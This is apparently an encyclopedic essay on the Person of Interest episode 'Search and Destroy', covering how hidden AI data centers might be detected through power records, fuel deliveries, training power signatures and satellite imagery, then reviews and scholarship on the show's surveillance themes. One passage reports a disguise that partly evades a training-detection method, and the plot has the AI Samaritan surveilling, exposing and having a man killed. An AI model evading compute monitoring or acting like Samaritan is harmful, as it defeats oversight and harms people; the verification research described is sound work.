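| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | Air-cooled chillers, as on many ordinary buildings |
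| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

Data centers use power at a nearly constant rate day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters and cold stores. A utility's records can therefore identify possible data centers but can't confirm them. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that this method needs the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a data center could refuse. More efficient chips will make the method less effective by reducing the power needed for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, computing that takes 130 megawatts now would take about 12 megawatts in five years.

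A site that generates its own power doesn't appear in the utility's records. This is presumably why Samaritan buys diesel, but fuel deliveries can be noticed too. A large generator produces very roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, so a 10-megawatt site would burn about 17,000 gallons a day, or two tanker trucks' worth. People would notice that many deliveries even without seeing the accounts. A 100-kilowatt site would need only about 170 gallons a day, which might pass for heating oil if the company's founder were less curious than the one in the episode.

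Inspectors can learn more about a site they already know about if they can put a power meter on it. Training a large AI model alternates between bursts of calculation and pauses while the chips exchange results, about once a second, so its power draw has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to follow this rhythm even as it drifts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them.

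Only one of the eight tested ways of disguising a run worked. It hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result. All the power data were simulated, so real data centers may be messier. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

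Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much hidden work is going on. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, concludes that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing can be hidden.

Analysts can also estimate electricity use without a meter. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment at one of China's largest AI sites. They calculated how much heat the equipment could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use. They left out one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Blurred fan blades and water vapor above the towers showed which of the other buildings were running.

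Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the data center at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. The estimate depends heavily on which chips are inside. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 170 megawatts would run about 130,000 actual H100s, but Huawei's chips do less computing with the same power. Horinger is also a publicly known site, so the estimate shows how well outsiders can measure a data center, not whether they could find a secret one.

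Samaritan's forest site would be much harder to spot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests infrared images and inspections for hidden rooms. But a map in the episode places the bunker in an apparently empty wood on Staten Island, which nobody is likely to inspect. Without large cooling equipment above ground, the site probably can't hold much more than the 100 H100s that would fit in a shipping container.

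That would be enough for the search, because Castellum's scanner runs on its customers' computers and uses their electricity. The company only has to send out the new signature and receive reports, of which there are hardly any because the scan finds nothing. The search alone shouldn't have raised Castellum's power bill enough for Khan to notice. Either Samaritan was running something else there, or the writers used the higher bill to give Khan a clue.

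## What critics and scholars say about the episode and AI surveillance

Reviewers cared more about the acting, the pace and whether the episode advanced the season's story than about Castellum's power bill. Most liked the episode. About 8.67 million Americans watched it the night it aired, roughly 5% fewer than watched the previous episode. Recordings played over the next week brought the total to 11.99 million. They raised the share of adults aged 18 to 49 who watched from 1.3% to 2.1%, a larger proportional increase than in the total audience.

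### What the reviewers disagreed about

Alexa Planje of the A.V. Club gave the episode an A. Planje didn't think it was the most cerebral episode of the series but admired its execution, including the restless camera and the actors playing Khan's wife and assistant, who make a strong impression in very short scenes. Planje also noticed that the locations trace Khan's fall, from a bright boardroom at the top of a skyscraper to Rikers Island and finally to a dark, anonymous building.

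Matt Fowler of IGN gave the episode 8.8 out of 10. He found it frightening that Samaritan could railroad Khan into prison to kill him there, and thought the bollards showed that the AI could be physically dangerous without human help. He enjoyed Root's fight with Martine but preferred their earlier one.

Doux Reviews gave the episode two out of four, mostly because of the episodes around it. The reviewer thought the series had drifted since early February and was becoming an ordinary CBS procedural that solves one case a week. Khan's case touched on the war between the AIs but left all of the reviewer's questions about it unresolved. One of the site's readers made the opposite complaint, that nearly every Number now led back to the war and the writers no longer bothered to develop the person in danger.

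Reviewers disagreed about whether the episode conceals Samaritan's role. Planje described a bait and switch, with one false clue after another pointing to a personal grudge against Khan. SpoilerTV thought Samaritan's guilt was obvious from the start, and that this improved the episode by leaving more time for what Samaritan wanted.

The reviewers also disagreed about how strong Samaritan is. io9 thought it looked nervous and prone to mistakes, while SpoilerTV saw an all-knowing AI that was improving at every turn. Oshiro felt helpless watching Samaritan take less than a day to undo everything Khan tried. SpoilerTV's evidence is weak, since the search it admired had just failed. But the two impressions are compatible, because Samaritan's power depends on what its cameras and records cover. Khan has an office, a marriage and a medical history, so Samaritan knows almost everything about him.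 It knows very little about the Machine, which has none of these.

### How the episode shows surveillance

The series often cuts to surveillance camera footage with the AI's labels laid over it. Planje praised these shots in "Search and Destroy". According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan classes people who work against its aims as threats, people who depart from social norms as deviants, and people who work for it as assets. The label on Khan gives his category and what Samaritan plans to do about him, but not the reason. He never gets a chance to see or dispute the label.

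Planje also singled out the last shot of Khan, on the floor, looking up at Samaritan's screen. Samaritan has watched him through its cameras for the whole episode, but when he looks back, he sees only a logo. Doux Reviews noticed something odd about Khan's eye and decided it was probably a reflection, but still hoped he would return as a cyborg.

Samaritan isolates Khan by publishing true information about his health and marriage. Oshiro, whose review opens with a warning about ableism, thought Samaritan exposed Khan's bipolar disorder so that people would more easily believe he was a terrible person.

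Other responses show how easily the tactic works. Doux Reviews lists the disorder among things Khan had done, between insulting a friend and lying about photographs, although an illness isn't an action. A SpoilerTV reader thought Khan could never have joined Finch's team because he was paranoid, even though his suspicions were correct. Finch makes the same mistake when he takes Khan for a likely perpetrator.

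### From surveillance to AI

When the series began in 2011, many viewers still saw mass surveillance of Americans as science fiction. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that he had based much of the Machine on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program under Admiral John Poindexter designed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. Congress cut off its funding in 2003.

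Nolan's writers asked how anyone could build a surveillance system without letting officials abuse it. Their answer was a black box, which takes in everything and gives out only a result. Nolan compared it to Gmail, which people accept because a machine reads their messages and a human doesn't. The comparison is weak because Samaritan can use Khan's emails to ruin him even if nobody at Decima reads them.

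In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance programs, including PRISM, which collected data from large internet companies. More than a year earlier, *Person of Interest* had shown an NSA analyst who discovers that his agency is illegally spying on Americans. The New Republic's *NSA Surveillance on TV* listed the series among shows that had anticipated PRISM.

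Nolan reacted to the leaks "with a mixture of jubilation and horror". But he pointed out that they were hardly news to careful newspaper readers, since the NSA whistleblower William Binney had been talking publicly about such programs for years. The muted response worried him more. Plageman blamed convenience, and admitted that he had tried more private ways of browsing the web and found they slowed everything down.

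Nolan also worried about data storage. He said citizens might trust the current president with their emails, but the government could still have them three presidents later. Khan's emails illustrate the problem on a smaller scale, since they sat harmlessly on a server until someone new got hold of them.

Plageman said that by season 4 everyone understood surveillance was real, so the writers had asked what was coming next and settled on artificial intelligence (Siegel, 2014, *‘Person of Interest’ Season 4 will tackle big questions about AI*). The change was more gradual than this suggests, because Nolan had already promised in 2013 that the second half of season 3 would explore AI. "Search and Destroy" combines both subjects by having an AI leak private data, a fear from the Snowden years.

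### Whether the series criticizes surveillance or excuses it

Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that he had occasionally read that the series was a defense of PRISM and the surveillance state. He called this ridiculous and said the writers wanted to pose questions without supplying answers. But he also said the series takes for granted that a system like the Machine could be a good thing in the right hands. That assumption already answers the biggest question, and the show's scholarly critics focus their criticism on it.

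Some opponents of surveillance like the show. Maass, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it the best possible kind of homework, although certain episodes made him cringe. Reason's *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine* found countless examples in the show of the folly of letting governments trade liberty for security. An essay on Gizmodo praised a season 3 scene for reminding viewers, "for an instant", that even the Machine is a step backward for democratic freedom.

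In *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance* (*Television & New Media*, 2023), Grondin and Hogue study how the series portrays its invented technology and how such portrayals help shape social order. They conclude that the series adds to the hype about big data as a cure-all and makes surveillance seem banal. They argue that it could have supported a thorough analysis of the politics of algorithmic surveillance, but is too uncritical about an AI's ability to detect threats.

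The heroes of the series sometimes misread a Number, as Finch does with Khan, but the Number itself is almost never wrong. Khan really is in danger when the Machine picks him out. A real system would have to find people like him among millions who are safe. Characters in an early episode say that someone is killed in New York every 18 hours, or about 487 people a year. Suppose a system identified every one of those victims in a city of eight million and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of everybody else. It would still raise about 8,000 false alarms a year, and only about 6% of its Numbers would belong to people in danger.

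MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* criticizes the series for making the Machine lovable. Its writer had earlier found the show's view of surveillance bleak, but reconsidered after the fifth and final season. In that season's frightening opening titles, glitches interrupt the usual narration as Samaritan reclassifies the heroes from assets to threats. The episodes then ease that fear by having the Machine take on Root's appearance, recount its moral education and teach its human agents about sacrifice. The writer sees the same pattern in other counterterrorism dramas, where a female agent's tears let the audience feel bad "around" a practice without feeling bad about it.

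Finch's scruples may have a similar effect in "Search and Destroy". He refuses to carry a gun, and SpoilerTV praised his dedication to his morals. Reese spies on Khan outside his home, follows him to work and watches him in a bar. Several commenters objected to Finch's refusal to shoot, but none of the reviewers objected to the spying. This is decent evidence for Grondin and Hogue's claim that the series makes surveillance banal.

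Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016), in *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction*, are more concerned with the powerlessness of ordinary people. They analyze selected scenes from the first four seasons using sociologist Frank Furedi's work on fear. Furedi argues that since September 11, 2001, Western societies have stopped asking how probable a disaster is and now treat any possible disaster as a matter of time. He adds that these societies increasingly see people as vulnerable and in need of protection. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez find both attitudes in the series, where anyone might turn out to be a killer and most people with a Number are waiting for rescue. By their count, victims outnumber aggressors 16 to 7 in season 1 and 20 to 1 in season 3.

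Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez accept that the series shows corrupt police, illegal detention and torture, but consider its criticism too weak to make it a work of resistance. The heroes never try activism or politics. Vigilance, the one organized movement against surveillance, turns out to be Decima's creation. They cite Greer's remark in "Search and Destroy" that Root has been "unfortunately honoring the wrong god" to illustrate a world in which people are subject to higher powers.

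Khan is an exception to the pattern of the passive victim. He deduces that an AI is after him, steals an ID and reaches the power meters before the police catch him. But his initiative gets him killed, and SpoilerTV drew the moral that curiosity killed the cat. That moral is very close to the one that worries Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, who think the series promotes silence and caution.

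Trapero-Llobera (2020) is kinder to the series. Her article in the media studies journal *NECSUS*, *Tales from the cyborg society*, uses the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault to compare *Person of Interest* with the anime *Psycho-Pass*, the television drama *Humans* and the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Foucault used the panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, as a model of modern power. Trapero-Llobera argues that the Machine and the AI in *Psycho-Pass* turn people into numbers and open the way to totalitarian rule, represented in *Person of Interest* by Samaritan, and that citizens unknowingly help bring it about. She thinks that by showing this, the series makes viewers more aware and gives them a sense of agency.

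Castellum is a good example of unknowing help, since its customers install the scanner for their own protection. The article is less convincing when it calls Samaritan a replica of the Machine, because a replica would be unlikely to need to take over an antivirus company to look for code unlike any other in the world.

Trapero-Llobera thinks the series makes viewers more aware, while Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez think it discourages them from resisting, but none of them tested this on viewers. A close reading can establish what is on the screen and which patterns recur, as the count of victims does, but finding out whether the series changes anyone's attitude to surveillance would take surveys or experiments. Reviews record real reactions, such as Doux Reviews' worry about how much private information is online, but only from a few people who chose to write.

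Khan's story is a stronger argument against surveillance than the series as a whole. He gets no hearing, and he can't appeal to a court or a newspaper because nobody would believe him. The good machine rings a payphone to get him help, but the people who answer don't tell him what is happening, and he still dies.

Yet Khan would have died at Rikers if the Machine hadn't been watching him too. The only remedy for Samaritan's surveillance in the episode is more surveillance, by people with better intentions. Nolan said in 2013 that the series treats the surveillance state as a given, and nothing in "Search and Destroy" challenges that premise. The series is much more critical of the abuse of surveillance than of surveillance itself, so Grondin and Hogue's reading is more accurate than Nolan's claim that the series only raises questions.

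### Reassessments since 2025

In May 2025, Semafor reported that the AI boom had revived interest in *Person of Interest*, which had drawn large audiences but never much critical recognition. Nolan said people talked to him about the show more than almost anything else he had done. He denied having "any particular gift for prophecy" and said the pieces were there for anyone who cared to look.

Nolan's modesty is justified. In 2013 he told Smithsonian magazine that a machine as smart as a human was still a long way off, but in 2014 he was "pretty confident" that one would emerge within ten years. Semafor recalled the second forecast and judged it about right. Nolan had also sought out people who were building AI, including DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, so he had a good chance of describing the technology early.

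The series also showed early how AI would change the use of cameras. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, warned in 2019 that computers were learning to understand the objects and actions in a video. Until then, most stored footage went unwatched because it contained nothing of interest, and hardly anyone monitored cameras live. The shortage of people to watch protected everyone's privacy a little, but that protection is disappearing because, as of 2026, commercial AI models can describe a video and answer questions about it. Samaritan can follow Khan around New York all day because it doesn't need people to watch the cameras.

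In a February 2026 interview on WIRED's podcast *BIG INTV*, Nolan described himself as still a techno-optimist and argued that AI might help new filmmakers without replacing Hollywood. He worries mostly about people, and said in a 2024 interview quoted by Semafor that he was afraid of humans "misusing or being misled by these technologies". In the episode, Khan's directors are misled in this way when they vote to fire him.
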